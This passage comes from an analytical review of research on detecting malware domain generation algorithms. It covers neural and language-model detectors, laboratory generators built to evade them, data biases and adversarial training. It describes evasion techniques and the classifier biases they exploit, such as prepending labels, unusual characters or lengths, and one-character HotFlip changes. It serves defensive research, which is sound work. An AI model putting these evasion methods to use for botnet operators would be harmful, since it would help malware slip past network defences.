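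| Generated names available | Matsnu | Rovnix | Pizd | Suppobox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 89.5% | 80.9% | 34.7% | 34.9% |
| 240 | 91.8% | 90.1% | 91.1% | 60.6% |
| 960 | 97.0% | 95.5% | 69.7% | 89.8% |

The "Rovnix" here has a word list, so it is probably the malware that Plohmann files under Gozi.

The Matsnu result is good evidence that the classifier did more than memorise words. Thirty names can contain only a small part of a list of more than 1,300 words, so most of the words in the test must have been new to it. The evidence from Suppobox is weaker. With 30 names available, the classifier trained on 24, which contain at most 48 different words, and caught about a third of the test names. With 960, it trained on 768, enough to include most of a 384-word list, and caught 90%. The improvement could come from memorising words or from having more examples, which helps any classifier.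 Matsnu's longer names may also have been easier to catch, because three or four unrelated words are more conspicuous than two.

The small benign test set makes the lowest error rates uncertain. An FPR of 0.1% on 3,000 names means three false alarms, so a few unusual benign names can change the result substantially. This may explain why the Pizd classifier got worse with more examples. Koh and Rhodes also report that a Matsnu classifier caught 91.2% of names at an FPR of 1 in 10,000. With 3,000 benign names, it must have raised no false alarms. A true FPR of nearly 1 in 1,000 would produce the same result about one time in twenty.

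One classifier for all four families did less well. With 200 examples of each, it caught 93% of the generated names at an FPR of 1% but only 63% at 0.1%. Koh and Rhodes left testing on a family absent from training for future work.

Subword tokens fall between characters and whole words. A tokenizer keeps common strings whole and breaks up rare ones, so it might split heavenshake into "heaven" and "shake" but divide a random name almost letter by letter. In *Use of subword tokenization for domain generation algorithm classification*, Liew and Law (2023) fed these tokens to a convolutional network and an LSTM to improve results on word-looking families, and reported excellent performance. A scheme that chose a method to suit the type of DGA did even better, which suggests that subword tokens were not the best choice for every type. A companion paper, *Word encoding for word-looking DGA-based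 Botnet classification*, uses whole words instead. Lee and colleagues object that one earlier word-level method suited only word-based DGAs and failed on purely random names.

Whether tokens help with a new word list depends partly on where the tokenizer's vocabulary comes from. A vocabulary built from general text should contain most ordinary words, while one built from the training names will favour the words in the training lists. *DomURLs_BERT* (2024) describes a language model pretrained on a large multilingual collection of web addresses and domain names, then trained to detect malicious ones. It outperformed character-based networks on tests that included generated names. But the pretraining data also contained generated names, so the model may have encountered some families' words before detection training began.

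### Bilbo and its trial in a company network

Highnam and colleagues built Bilbo, a detector that uses only the characters in a name. It passes each name through both an LSTM and a convolutional network with filters of two to six characters, and a further layer learns how to weigh the two sets of results. They trained it on Gozi, Matsnu and Suppobox names that DGArchive had collected in 2016 and 2017, and on an equal number of names from Alexa's list.

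On held-out names from the same three families, Bilbo caught 97.7% of the generated names and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the benign ones. (The paper's results table repeats the precision figures in the true positive rate column, so the 97.7% comes from the recall column, which measures the same thing.) Bilbo classified 96.6% of all names correctly, compared with 96.5% for the LSTM alone, so the combination made little difference here. Suppobox supplied 78% of the generated names, so the combined score for the three families mostly reflects that one.

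Highnam and colleagues then trained Bilbo on two of the families and tested it on the third. Accuracy fell to between 62% and 67%, when guessing would give about 50%. The paper doesn't print detection rates for this test, but they follow approximately from its other figures if half of the test names were benign:

| Family absent from training | Accuracy | Share of its names caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
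| Gozi | 67% | 38% |
| Suppobox | 67% | 43% |
| Matsnu | 62% | 28% |

Bilbo still scored a randomly chosen generated name higher than a randomly chosen benign one between 80% and 91% of the time. But most generated names from unfamiliar families scored below 0.5, the threshold that had worked for familiar ones. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also flagged more benign names.

The best detectors on known families were not the best on new ones. A plain neural network with a single hidden layer had by far the worst result in the first test, wrongly flagging 19.5% of benign names. But it was more accurate than Bilbo when Gozi or Matsnu was left out of the training data, at 75% and 72% respectively. These tests still had some overlap between training and test data, because Gozi and Matsnu names share many short strings and one of the two families was always in the training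 data.

The researchers also ran Bilbo on live traffic at a large financial company, using two two-hour periods in August and November 2017 that contained about 65,000 distinct domain names. They compared Bilbo's high scores with the company's web filter decisions and VirusTotal's blocklists. Bilbo picked out a group of similar names, including attacksspaghetti.com and substratumfilter.com, that a single machine had looked up. The company had already taken that machine out of service because it was extremely slow. Four more names, including boilingbeetle and nervoussummer, led to networks of domains whose names joined unrelated words and which shared an internet address.

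The paper's abstract says Bilbo found at least five potential command-and-control networks that commercial tools had not flagged. According to the results section, however, the web filter had blocked some of the domains, and the networks carried advertising, apparently under generated names meant to get past ad blockers. Bilbo had therefore recognised names that probably came from an algorithm, but it had not found a botnet. The researchers had no reliable labels for the traffic, so the trial gives neither a TPR nor an FPR. At the 4.5% FPR of the laboratory test, 65,000 benign names would produce about 2,900 false alarms.

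### Language models as detectors

Large language models have read far more ordinary text than any of these detectors, so they might notice when two words make an unlikely pair. Leyva La O and colleagues tested this with Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion adjustable numbers. In one version, they put labelled examples into the prompt and asked the model to classify a new name. In the other, they fine-tuned the model (continued its training) on two million labelled names.

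The prompted model was nearly useless with 500 examples, because it flagged 88% of benign names. With 2,000 examples it reached 84% accuracy, and the fine-tuned model reached 94% with an FPR of 4%. The detection rates by family show where fine-tuning helped:

| Family | 2,000 examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gozi | 80% | 97% |
| Nymaim | 28% | 90% |
| Suppobox | 15% | 92% |
| Matsnu | 15% | 79% |
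| Virut | 37% | 66% |
| TinyNuke | 86% | 0% |

The prompted model missed 85% of Suppobox and Matsnu names even though its prompt contained about 18 examples of each family, so a general knowledge of English was not enough. Names without words can also be hard to detect. The Virut name pyycva.com, for example, has only six letters before the ".com", which gives any detector little information.

The TinyNuke result is strange. The example TinyNuke name in *The machines are watching* (Pelayo-Benedet, Rodríguez and Gañán, 2025) has 32 hexadecimal characters, as Bamital's names do, and the fine-tuned model caught practically all of Bamital's. A mistake in the data or processing seems at least as likely an explanation as a real weakness in the model.

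Leyva La O and colleagues also withheld 14 families from training. The fine-tuned Llama 3 model's accuracy fell from 94% on familiar families to 79% on these, while that of LA_Bin07, a much smaller detector that combines an LSTM with attention, fell from 90% to 85%. Llama 3 caught 63% of the generated names from the new families and LA_Bin07 caught 77%, though LA_Bin07 also flagged more benign names (8% against 5%).

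In this test, the fine-tuned Llama 3's detection rate depended much more on whether a family had appeared in training than on whether its names contained words. It caught an average of 62% of names from the three new word-based families and 63% from the eleven others. It caught 90% of names from Pizd, which joins words, but only 1% from Bumblebee, whose names look random.

The fine-tuned model was also much slower than LA_Bin07, taking 3.5 seconds per query instead of 0.03. Leyva La O and colleagues suggest running the fast detector first and sending only suspicious names to the language model. That would remove some false alarms, but it could not catch malicious names that the fast detector had passed as benign.

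Between December 2024 and early January 2025, Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues tested nine commercial language models, without fine-tuning, on 25,000 generated names from 25 families and 25,000 benign names from Tranco. With a minimal prompt, accuracy ranged from 77.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 89.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude caught 97.4% of the generated names but also flagged 18.8% of the benign ones. Mistral Large had the lowest false positive rate, 13.2%, which would still mean 132,000 false alarms per million benign lookups. Telling the models to consider features such as randomness and pronounceability made little difference.

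These scores are for models from 2024, which their makers have since replaced. They also don't show how the models would handle completely new names, because the models may well have been trained on some of the generated names, word lists and reimplemented algorithms that analysts have published on the web.

In another test, the researchers gave the models ten examples from each family and asked them which family a name came from. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of a family's names that the model identified with the share of its attributions to that family that were correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 94% and 99% on Gozi, Matsnu, Nymaim2 and Suppobox. Mistral Large scored 91% on Suppobox but only 14% on Matsnu and 13% on Nymaim2. Every name in this test was malicious, so Claude's result shows that it could tell Matsnu from Suppobox but not whether it could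 tell either from a benign name.

The researchers also tested the models on 50,000 benign names from the University of Zaragoza's DNS records, all under domains on the Tranco list. For most models, accuracy was 11% to 24% lower than on the earlier benign names from Tranco, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hardly changed. The paper equates this drop with 5,500 to 12,000 false alarms, but that seems to count only the additional errors, so the total was probably higher. Many legitimate services put random-looking labels in front of a familiar registrable name. Prompting the models to concentrate on the registrable name and its ending improved the results.

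Menisov, Morgunov and Timashov (2026), in *An approach to contextual example mining for DGA domain identification*, study how to choose the examples for a model's prompt. Better examples might help the model recognise a new family, but only after analysts have discovered it.

### Later families and operators who adapt

Withholding a family from training is the closest a benchmark comes to testing a detector on future malware, but analysts had already found that family and researchers had chosen it. In a 2026 presentation, Pelayo-Benedet notes that trained detectors reach 99% accuracy on their own test sets and then fail on families absent from training. Lee and colleagues tested detectors on data from later years and found that performance declined.

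Highnam and colleagues tested their detectors on later names. Bilbo, trained on data from 2016 and 2017, caught 90% of Matsnu's names, 95% of Gozi's and more than 99% of Suppobox's from a single day in November 2019. This is encouraging for those three families, but if their word lists had stayed the same, the later names were new combinations of words already in the training data. The test also included no benign names from 2019, so it could not show whether false alarms had increased.

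Tests on a fixed set of names also cannot show how an operator would respond to detection. An operator who learned that a detector recognised one word list could replace the list. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out that existing dictionary-based DGAs use a limited set of words, and found that more varied names from a language model were a significant challenge for existing detectors.

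## Laboratory generators built to test classifiers

Some researchers build DGAs designed to evade classifiers and test them on published detectors. In many cases, they then retrain the detectors on the generated names to see whether accuracy recovers.

The experiments differ most in how much the attacker knows. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, call an attack white-box if it requires knowledge of a classifier's inner workings and black-box if it uses only the classifier's verdicts. They also note that security software is harder to attack than image classifiers because altered malware must still run. This constraint matters less for a DGA, which can use almost any valid, unregistered name.

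### Four generators from 2016 to 2019

*DeepDGA* (2016) describes two neural networks trained against each other, one to produce names that resemble those of popular websites and the other to tell them from real ones. The generator had full access to the other network. The researchers, two of whom had also worked on the LSTM detector of Woodbridge and colleagues, then tested the names on a random forest that used hand-made features and had played no part in the training. The names became harder for the forest to detect over three rounds and hardly changed after that. They include thellehm, lirneret and laner, which look a little like words.

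The forest's training data came from Alexa's top 10,000 names, ten real character-based families and DeepDGA. It caught only 48% of the DeepDGA names held back for testing. The researchers call this a 25-fold improvement in avoiding detection, because the forest caught 98% of names from the next hardest families. But their table gives 85% for Pykspa, so the forest missed 52% of DeepDGA's names and 15% of Pykspa's, a ratio of about 3.5. A forest that only had to separate DeepDGA's names from benign ones missed about 7%, which means that much of the difficulty came from covering eleven generators at once.

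Spooren, Preuveneers and colleagues built DeceptionDGA, a generator whose names statistically resemble benign ones on the features that FANCI measures (*Detection of Algorithmically Generated Domain Names used by Botnets*, 2019). They assumed an attacker who knows those features, has a working copy of the classifier and can download a list of popular websites. Their test set combined 100,000 DeceptionDGA names with 100,000 benign names registered under a well-known ending. A random forest with FANCI's features classified 59.9% of these names correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Its average accuracy on 26 real malware families was 93.7%.

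Both classifiers in this experiment had trained on names from DeceptionDGA. The random forest still performed close to chance, even with about 80,000 of these names as examples. However, it lacked several of FANCI's usual features because the test used only the registrable part of each name.

The LSTM's accuracy also fell, from an average of 98.7% to 85.5%, although Spooren and colleagues had not designed the names to fool an LSTM. Woodbridge and colleagues had argued that a network that learns its own features would be hard for an attacker to evade without access to its training data. The LSTM did withstand the names much better than the random forest, but it wrongly flagged 16% of benign names.

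*CharBot* (Peck, Nie and colleagues, 2019) generates domain names by making small changes to the names of popular websites. It needs no knowledge of the detector, not even its verdicts. The researchers tested it on two random forests, FANCI and B-RF, and on LSTM.MI, a version of the LSTM that compensates for malware families with few examples. They trained the classifiers on a million Alexa names and a million generated names from a commercial feed.

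At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LSTM.MI caught 96.8% of ordinary generated names but only 5.6% of CharBot's. B-RF caught 85.7% of the ordinary names and 1.7% of CharBot's. The researchers could not get FANCI's false positive rate that low. At a rate of 1%, FANCI caught 74.5% of the ordinary names and 3% of CharBot's.

CharBot altered names from the same Alexa list used to train the detectors, which might have made the detectors easier to fool. Peck and colleagues therefore repeated the test with benign names from real DNS traffic. LSTM.MI then caught 15% of CharBot's names, but its detection rate for ordinary generated names fell to 82%.

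CharBot's names also resemble typing errors, which were probably rare among the benign names in both tests. A detector that learned to flag CharBot's names might raise many more false alarms on failed lookups than in the tests.

*MaskDGA* (Sidi, Nadler and Shabtai, 2019) alters names from existing DGAs, using a substitute classifier to guide the changes. The attacker cannot see the target detector but can train the substitute on public collections of generated names. In tests on four neural networks, using a dataset with 100,000 benign names and 20 malware families, the attack reduced the average F1 score from 0.977 to 0.495. Random changes of the same extent reduced it to about 0.77, so the detectors were also sensitive to untargeted changes. The substitute and the detectors were trained on different names from the same dataset, and this shared source probably helped the attack.

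Sidi and colleagues take an average recall of 0.575 to mean that a typical detector missed 42.5% of the altered names. This conflicts with the other figures. One network has a precision of 0.68, a recall of 0.52 and an F1 of 0.39, but the F1 of a single class always lies between its precision and its recall. The figures are consistent with an average over equal numbers of benign and malicious names, where good results on the benign names raise the average. In that case, the detectors missed roughly four in five altered names.

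But an operator could not have registered all of those names. Two of the five altered names printed in the paper contain underscores, and a registrable name can contain only letters, digits and hyphens.

### Khaos, PKDGA and ReplaceDGA

Later generators mostly develop the same ideas. Khaos (Yun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) also trains neural networks against each other, and ReplaceDGA (2023) alters benign names. PKDGA (Nie, Shan and colleagues, 2022) improves its names by trial and error, using only a detector's classifications as feedback.

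Nie and colleagues compared several generators on six detectors trained on Alexa names and a sample from DGArchive. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector finds a random generated name more suspicious than a random benign one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. These averages follow from their results:

| Generator | Average AUC over six detectors |
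|---|---|
| Kraken (real malware, random letters) | 91.7% |
| Gozi (real malware, joined words) | 77.1% |
| Khaos, trained against one of the six detectors | 77.0% |
| Suppobox (real malware, joined words) | 76.5% |
| PKDGA, trained against one of the six detectors | 73.5% |
| PKDGA, trained against each detector in turn | 52.5% |

The paper's abstract reports that PKDGA reduces detection performance from 91.7% to 52.5%. The 91.7% is the average for Kraken, the easiest to detect of the generators compared. Detection performance is 24 percentage points lower for PKDGA than for Suppobox, which CrowdStrike analysed in 2013.

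PKDGA also needs the verdicts of the particular detector it faces. When it had trained against only one of the six detectors, its average AUC was just 3 points lower than Suppobox's, and that advantage came entirely from the detector it had trained against. On the other five, its average AUC was 78%, compared with 74% for Suppobox, so simply joining words, as Suppobox does, evaded those detectors slightly better.

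Khaos also worked mainly against the network it was trained against. In another test, a version trained against a convolutional network reduced that network's AUC to 54%, but an LSTM still reached 94%. A version trained against the LSTM reduced the LSTM's AUC to 49%, but the convolutional network reached 99.7%. CharBot and DeceptionDGA, by contrast, also fooled detectors they had not been designed to fool. One likely reason is that they imitate benign names in general, whereas each version of Khaos exploited the weaknesses of a single network.

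Nie and colleagues suggest that an attacker could learn a detector's verdicts by trying to register names. They assume that the registration system refuses any name its detector flags as generated, and they tested the idea on a private server set up to do this. A company that runs a detector on its own network would not give outsiders its verdicts.

### Does retraining help?

In adversarial training, a classifier's training data includes names made to fool it. The DeepDGA and CharBot papers reached seemingly opposite conclusions about this method, but they addressed different questions.

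*DeepDGA* tests whether such names help a detector recognise real malware that it has never seen. The experiment withheld each of ten families in turn and trained the random forest on the other nine, with and without 10,000 DeepDGA names. At an FPR of 1%, the detection rate rose for four families, by at most 4 points, stayed the same for four and fell for two. The paper reports an average rise from 68% to 70%, but the ten families' rates average 82.2% without the added names and 83.0% with them. This is weak support for the claim that the added names hardened the classifier. None of the ten families forms names by joining words, so the test doesn't show whether the method would help detect families that do.

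Peck and colleagues asked whether a detector can learn to catch the generator that fooled it. They added 100,000 names from one laboratory generator at a time and retrained their classifiers. These are the shares that LSTM.MI then caught at an FPR of 0.1%:

| Names added to training | CharBot names caught | DeepDGA names caught | DeceptionDGA names caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 34.0% | 4.0% |
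| CharBot | 55.2% | 92.5% | 19.7% |
| DeepDGA | 12.4% | 98.4% | 7.3% |
| DeceptionDGA | 23.6% | 88.7% | 40.3% |

Retraining worked very well against DeepDGA. Against CharBot, it raised LSTM.MI's detection rate tenfold, but LSTM.MI still missed 45% of the names. B-RF barely improved, from 1.7% to 1.8%. Retraining also slightly lowered LSTM.MI's detection rate for ordinary generated names, from 96.8% to 95.5%. Peck and colleagues conclude that retraining is "not a viable defense strategy". That conclusion is fair for a system that must block the one name an operator has registered, but less clearly so for one that only needs to detect an infected machine making many lookups.

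At an FPR of 1%, the retrained LSTM.MI caught 81% of CharBot's names and the retrained B-RF caught 64%. Peck and colleagues consider that FPR too high for practical use, so their disagreement with those more hopeful about retraining is partly about how many false alarms a network can tolerate.

Sidi and colleagues had more success against their own generator, MaskDGA. After they retrained each of their four networks with 2,000 MaskDGA names, F1 scores rose to between 0.80 and 0.96, but the average score against DeepDGA's names fell from 0.775 to 0.668. In Peck and colleagues' table, training on one generator always helped at least a little against the others, so whether the benefit extends to other generators evidently depends on the detector and the data.

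Sidi and colleagues also tried retraining with DeepDGA names, but this gave almost no protection against MaskDGA. However, they write that they labelled the DeepDGA names as benign, which would teach a detector to accept such names. The result is therefore hardly a fair test of what the DeepDGA researchers proposed.

Peck and colleagues suspect that the weakness is inherent in judging a name by its text alone, though tests on three classifiers cannot establish that. They recommend also using other information, such as the IP addresses a name resolves to and when machines look it up. Sivaguru, one of the CharBot researchers, found in a 2019 thesis, *Hardening Inline DGA Classifiers Against Adversarial Attacks*, that classifiers with such information resisted attacks better than those using only the name.

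### A critique of 14 studies

Drichel and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of this kind, which cover all seven generators above. Only two, including MaskDGA, stated a threat model, meaning an explicit account of what the attacker knows and can do. Only two used real-world data, and twelve tested three attacks or fewer.

The studies also tested defences poorly or not at all. Five showed that detectors were vulnerable but did not try to harden them. Four retrained detectors and tested them only against attacks used in the retraining. The other five trained on a single attack and tested on one or two others. In practice, a company would train its detector on every known attack and need it to catch new ones, and none of these designs tests that well. Drichel and colleagues' own study trained on many attacks and tested on ones left out, with mixed results.

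The review's count of threat models is a little harsh. Peck and colleagues explain what CharBot's attacker knows and wants, and Spooren and colleagues list what their attacker would need, but the review credits neither with a threat model. Drichel and colleagues argue for a stricter standard, under which a detector should withstand an attacker who knows everything about it, just as a good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works.

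They also object to attacks that make only small changes. Researchers who attack image classifiers keep their changes small so people won't notice, but nobody normally reads the names an infected machine looks up. A detector hardened against small changes could still fail against larger ones.

The criticism of the training data is potentially the most damaging. Drichel and colleagues report that detectors trained on real failed lookups instead of popular websites caught more than 99% of the names from CharBot and DeceptionDGA. They say this result "completely calls into question" the earlier evaluations.

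Their own results make that conclusion look too strong. They trained a newer detector on failed lookups from RWTH Aachen University and tested it on names published by other researchers. In the first of five training runs, before any hardening, it missed these shares:

| Generator | Names missed |
|---|---|
| Khaos | 79% |
| MaskDGA | 78% |
| DeceptionDGA | 74% |
| DeepDGA | 25% |

The detectors' different inputs probably explain the difference. Earlier detectors took the whole domain name as input and had learned shortcuts, such as relying on its ending. The newer one takes only the registrable part. The 99% may therefore reflect clues that an operator could easily change. Real data clearly affect the results, but they don't make these generators harmless.

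### Has real malware used any of them?

There is no evidence so far that any of these generators has appeared in real malware. Nie and colleagues marked DeepDGA, CharBot, MaskDGA and Khaos as unused in real botnets. Their list dates from December 2022 and omits DeceptionDGA and ReplaceDGA, so it can't rule out later use or the use of unlisted generators. They also added PKDGA to the code of Mirai, a widespread malware, but only on their own test machines.

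Some of the generators would be awkward to use. DeepDGA requires malware to carry a trained neural network, which Peck and colleagues put at 6.5 megabytes or more, about 40 times the size of CharBot. Sidi and colleagues say its names are often short and readable, so somebody may already own them, as an electrical supplier owned laner.com. However, Peck and colleagues found that 499 of 500 DeepDGA names were unregistered. Their names averaged more than 20 characters, while those printed in the original DeepDGA paper have 5 to 12, so the two groups are describing rather different output from the same generator.

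CharBot has neither problem, since it is small and simple and all 500 of its sampled names were unregistered. It has not been found in known malware, perhaps because operators have had little need for it. Many still use random letters, which name-only classifiers catch easily, so they may not encounter such classifiers often enough to care. Analysts may also have missed a case.

VolatileCedar, real malware that used rearranged readable domain names, took an approach similar to CharBot's before any of these papers appeared. It was in Plohmann's collection by 2015.

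## Audits and hardening on recorded network traffic

Researchers first tested most laboratory generators against detectors trained on benign names from lists of popular websites. Three studies from RWTH Aachen University, published between 2020 and 2024, instead took their benign names from failed lookups recorded on the university's network and at Siemens.

### Near-perfect results in 2020

*Analyzing the Real-World Applicability of DGA Classifiers* gives several reasons for using lookups that end in NXDOMAIN. An infected machine produces these failures before it finds its server, so a detector can catch the machine before it receives any instructions. Failed lookups are also far fewer than successful ones and reveal less about what people do online.

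The researchers trained FANCI, an LSTM, a convolutional network and their own residual network, B-ResNet, on this traffic. All four received whole names, including the ending and any subdomains. Later work quotes B-ResNet's TPR of 99.98% at an FPR of 0.15% as the state of the art. When the researchers withheld one malware family at a time, B-ResNet caught an average of 97.2% of the withheld family's names.

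They then tested the classifiers on 150,000 names each from CharBot and DeceptionDGA, neither of which had been in the training data. These are the shares caught:

| Detector | CharBot, 1% FPR | CharBot, 0.1% FPR | DeceptionDGA, 1% FPR | DeceptionDGA, 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANCI | 98.1% | 94.3% | 99.99% | 98.9% |
| LSTM | 98.6% | 80.8% | 99.95% | 80.6% |
| Convolutional network | 99.0% | 94.1% | 99.99% | 95.2% |
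| B-ResNet | 98.8% | 92.1% | 99.96% | 93.7% |

The detection rate of about 99% therefore applies only at an FPR of 1%. At 0.1%, the LSTM missed almost a fifth of the names from both generators. The researchers attribute the good results to the benign training data. CharBot and DeceptionDGA imitate popular websites, and failed lookups resemble those websites less than successful lookups do. They add that this doesn't make a detector robust in general, because an attacker with recordings from a large network could imitate failed lookups instead.

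They also ran B-ResNet on a month of failed lookups at Siemens in April 2019, which contained 27 million different names. The 20 trained copies flagged an average of 69,138 names. DGArchive already listed 13,870 of these, and the researchers identified another 5,833 as generated names missing from public sources. One group of these names joined three words with hyphens, as in manipulation-want-date.pw, so a detector trained on real traffic could find at least some word-based names that nobody had catalogued. The remaining 49,435 appeared to be false alarms, about 69 an hour. False alarms outnumbered correct detections by more than two to one, even though the FPR was only 0.18%.

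### Five biases in the training data

In *False Sense of Security*, Drichel and Meyer (2023) investigated what a detector of this kind had learned. They used explanation methods, which work backwards through a trained network to score how much each character contributed to the classification. They compared 20 such methods and kept five, then grouped names with similar scores and examined the groups by hand.

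The training data contained five biases, which are patterns that separated benign from malicious names but were only weakly related to whether an algorithm had produced a name.

Two of the biases concern the number of dots in a name and its length. Benign names in the training data averaged 7.1 dots, because many devices look up long internal addresses, while generated names averaged 1.1. No generated name was longer than 59 characters. The network had learned to treat names with many dots as benign, and probably very long ones too.

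A third bias concerned a common label at the front of some names. In the training data, 3,382 benign names began with it, but only 183 malicious ones did. Drichel and Meyer added the label to 585,907 generated names that the classifiers had caught, leaving the part that a criminal would have to register unchanged. The classifiers then missed 74% of them.

The fourth was reliance on the ending. The Mirai family generates all its names with one algorithm and uses three endings. When the researchers left Mirai out of training, the classifiers caught every Mirai name with either of two endings and missed every one with the third. The missed ending no longer occurred in the training data. Neither did ".tech", one of the two they caught, but the network seems to have treated it like ".ch", the Swiss ending, which was much more common among the generated names than the benign ones.

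The last bias made the classifiers look more accurate than they were. About 7.6% of the benign training names were invalid, for example because they lacked a real ending such as .com, whereas every generated name was valid. Many other benign names contained the university's own registrable name. A classifier can label both kinds benign without learning anything about generated names.

Drichel and Meyer studied a residual network in detail, then confirmed that the LSTM and the convolutional network had the same weaknesses. The biases therefore came from the data rather than from one network's design.

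### The cost of using only the registrable name

An operator can freely choose the ending and any labels in front of the registrable name, so Drichel and Meyer proposed giving the classifier only the registrable name. They removed information in steps and measured the loss in performance. In every row after the first, the data contain only valid names, and each registrable name appears at most once.

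| What the classifier received | Generated names caught | Benign names flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Whole names, original data | 99.98% | 0.26% |
| Whole names, valid and varied | 98.1% | 4.2% |
| The same without endings | 97.9% | 7.1% |
| Registrable name and ending | 93.7% | 7.6% |
| Registrable name only | 88.8% | 10.5% |

(The paper's text gives 89.1% as the detection rate in the last row, but the results table shows that this is the accuracy.)

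The FPR rose sixteenfold in the first step, although the classifier still received whole names, so most of the original benign names had evidently been easy. That does not make the 0.26% false, since real traffic is full of repeated and malformed names that a detector should pass. But the figure is little evidence of how the classifier treats a benign registrable name it has never encountered.

The classifier also caught none of the names from the malware families Redyms and Ud3. It used only the registrable name, and these families' distinguishing features must have been outside it.

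Drichel and Meyer then tested a registrable-name classifier under more realistic conditions. They trained it on university traffic and malware-generated names available by November 2017, then tested it on 311 million benign failed lookups from Siemens and the names that 46 malware families generated in April 2019. On average, it caught 85.7% of a family's names at an FPR of 0.5%. The FPR was much lower than the 10.5% in the table because the real traffic again contained many repeated names. At an FPR of 0.1% to 0.2%, the detection rate was 67% to 78%.

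Four of the 46 families were unknown when training ended. The classifier detected every name from three of them, but only 14.8% of names from the fourth, Nymaim2, which joins two ordinary words with a hyphen.

The researchers proposed running this classifier alongside one that receives the whole name, to recover what the registrable name leaves out. If only the whole-name classifier flags a domain, the evidence probably lies outside the registrable part, as with Redyms. If only the registrable-name classifier flags it, someone may be exploiting the biases. The pair helps against an operator who knows about the biases but may not help against one who can study both classifiers. Drichel and colleagues later adapted their attacks to such a pair and reliably evaded it.

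### Attacks that use full knowledge of the model

In a 2024 study, Drichel and colleagues tested how well a registrable-name classifier withstands deliberate evasion. After they reduced the university's 35 million failed lookups to distinct registrable names, only about 125,000 benign examples remained. They combined these with about as many generated names from 84 families, taking at most 2,350 from each so that the largest families wouldn't dominate. They trained five classifiers on different parts of this collection and attacked each with names it had not been trained on.

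The imagined attacker already has a DGA and wants to alter its output. The attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its learned weights, but cannot change the classifier or its training data. The attacker can change a name by any amount, as long as the result is valid, probably unregistered and different from the attack's earlier results.

An attacker with full knowledge of the network can calculate which changes will make a name look more benign. The network converts each character into a list of numbers, and most of the attacks shift those numbers to make the network more likely to classify the name as benign. The shifted numbers rarely match real characters, so another step converts them back into a usable name. Five ways of shifting the numbers and six ways of converting them back give 30 attacks. The remaining two attacks replace characters directly. They are HotFlip,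 originally developed for ordinary text, and a version of MaskDGA with access to the target classifier.

Nineteen of the 32 attacks raised the unhardened classifier's FNR to nearly 100%. HotFlip hid 94% of the names by changing only one character in each. The weakest attack left the FNR at about 10%, close to that of the 2023 registrable-name classifier without any attack.

These results are worst cases, since a botnet operator would rarely have the weights of a company's detector. The attacks are useful for finding weaknesses and producing difficult names to train on, but they provide little evidence of what existing malware can do.

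### How adversarial training works

In ordinary training, a network classifies a small batch of labelled names, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the errors. This repeats many thousands of times. In adversarial training, the program also attacks the network in its current state, labels the altered names as malicious and adds them to the batch. The attacks produce different names as the network changes, so the network can't rely on memorising one set. Peck and colleagues instead retrained on a fixed list of CharBot's names, which did not change with the network.

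Drichel and colleagues tried training on the shifted numbers, on the finished names, and alternating between the two. An operator could register only the finished names, but the shifted numbers cover more possibilities. Alternating worked best overall. Against attacks that produce usable names, its average false negative rate was 10.2% lower than with training on shifted numbers alone and 3.6% lower than with training on finished names alone.

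A classifier may resist the attacks used to train it and still fail against a new one. The researchers therefore repeated the training 13 times, each time leaving out one way of shifting the numbers, one way of converting them back, or one of the two attacks that replace characters directly. They then tested each classifier on the attacks left out of its training. This is similar to withholding a malware family from a benchmark.

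These are some of the FNRs from the first of the five training runs, with unhardened figures rounded:

| Attack | Unhardened | Hardened with all attacks | Hardened without this attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | over 99% | 96% | 99% |
| MaskDGA with access to the target | 99% | 77% | 92% |
| One form of projected gradient descent | about 100% | 79% | 90% |
| One form of the Carlini–Wagner attack | 98% | 25% | 24% |

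The classifier did just as well against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that evades detection, without training on it. Training on the attack mattered much more for MaskDGA. The classifier missed 96% of HotFlip's names even after training on that attack, so unfamiliarity only partly explains the 99% it missed without that training.

Drichel and colleagues argue that the remaining failures are less serious than they look, because an attacker with full knowledge and no limit on changes will eventually produce names that really do resemble benign ones, and a classifier should pass those. The results give this some support, since the names that evaded the hardened classifier were similar to benign ones in length and choice of characters. The argument can account for some of the failures after hardening, but not for those of the unhardened classifier, which failed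 when HotFlip changed a single character in a random string and left it still random.

Chance also affected the results. In the first run, several attacks still reached FNRs of 94% or 95% against the fully hardened classifier. Leaving one form of projected gradient descent out of training seemed to help greatly, cutting one of these rates from 95% to 42%. But when the researchers checked the other runs, they found that three of the five fully hardened classifiers were already about as robust as the ones trained without that attack. The same procedure had produced classifiers with different weaknesses, so it seems essential to attack every hardened classifier again before using it, as the researchers recommend.

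### Published generators and two further biases

None of the classifiers had trained on the names that other groups published. Hardening changed the first run's FNRs for these names as follows:

| Generator | Unhardened | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| DeceptionDGA | 74% | 74% |
| Khaos | 79% | 80% |
| MaskDGA | 78% | 48% |
| DeepDGA | 25% | 18% |

The large improvement was against MaskDGA, and the training had included a version of it. Without that version, the FNR for the published MaskDGA names was 71%. DeceptionDGA's FNR stayed between 69% and 76% whatever the researchers included in training or left out.

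This result is less encouraging than those for the 32 attacks. DeceptionDGA imitates the statistics of benign names without any knowledge of the target, as a real operator might. Adversarial training mostly teaches a network to correct mistakes that an attacker can find by examining the network. Names that are statistically close to benign ones are a different problem, and correcting those mistakes may not help much with them.

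The attacks did reveal two biases that the 2023 audit had missed. Drichel and colleagues compared the successful altered names with the training data and noticed unusual choices of characters and unusual lengths. A legal character that was almost absent from DGArchive but fairly common in the university's traffic made names look benign, as did lengths that hardly occurred in either source. Simple generators that exploited these two patterns, without access to the classifier's weights, had the following FNRs over all five runs:

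| Bias | Unhardened | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual characters | 99.9% | 40.0% |
| Unusual length | 96.0% | 2.4% |

The hardened classifiers had not trained on either generator, so this is good evidence that adversarial training can correct gaps in the data that nobody has identified. It corrected almost completely for length but less well for characters, where two in five names still went undetected.

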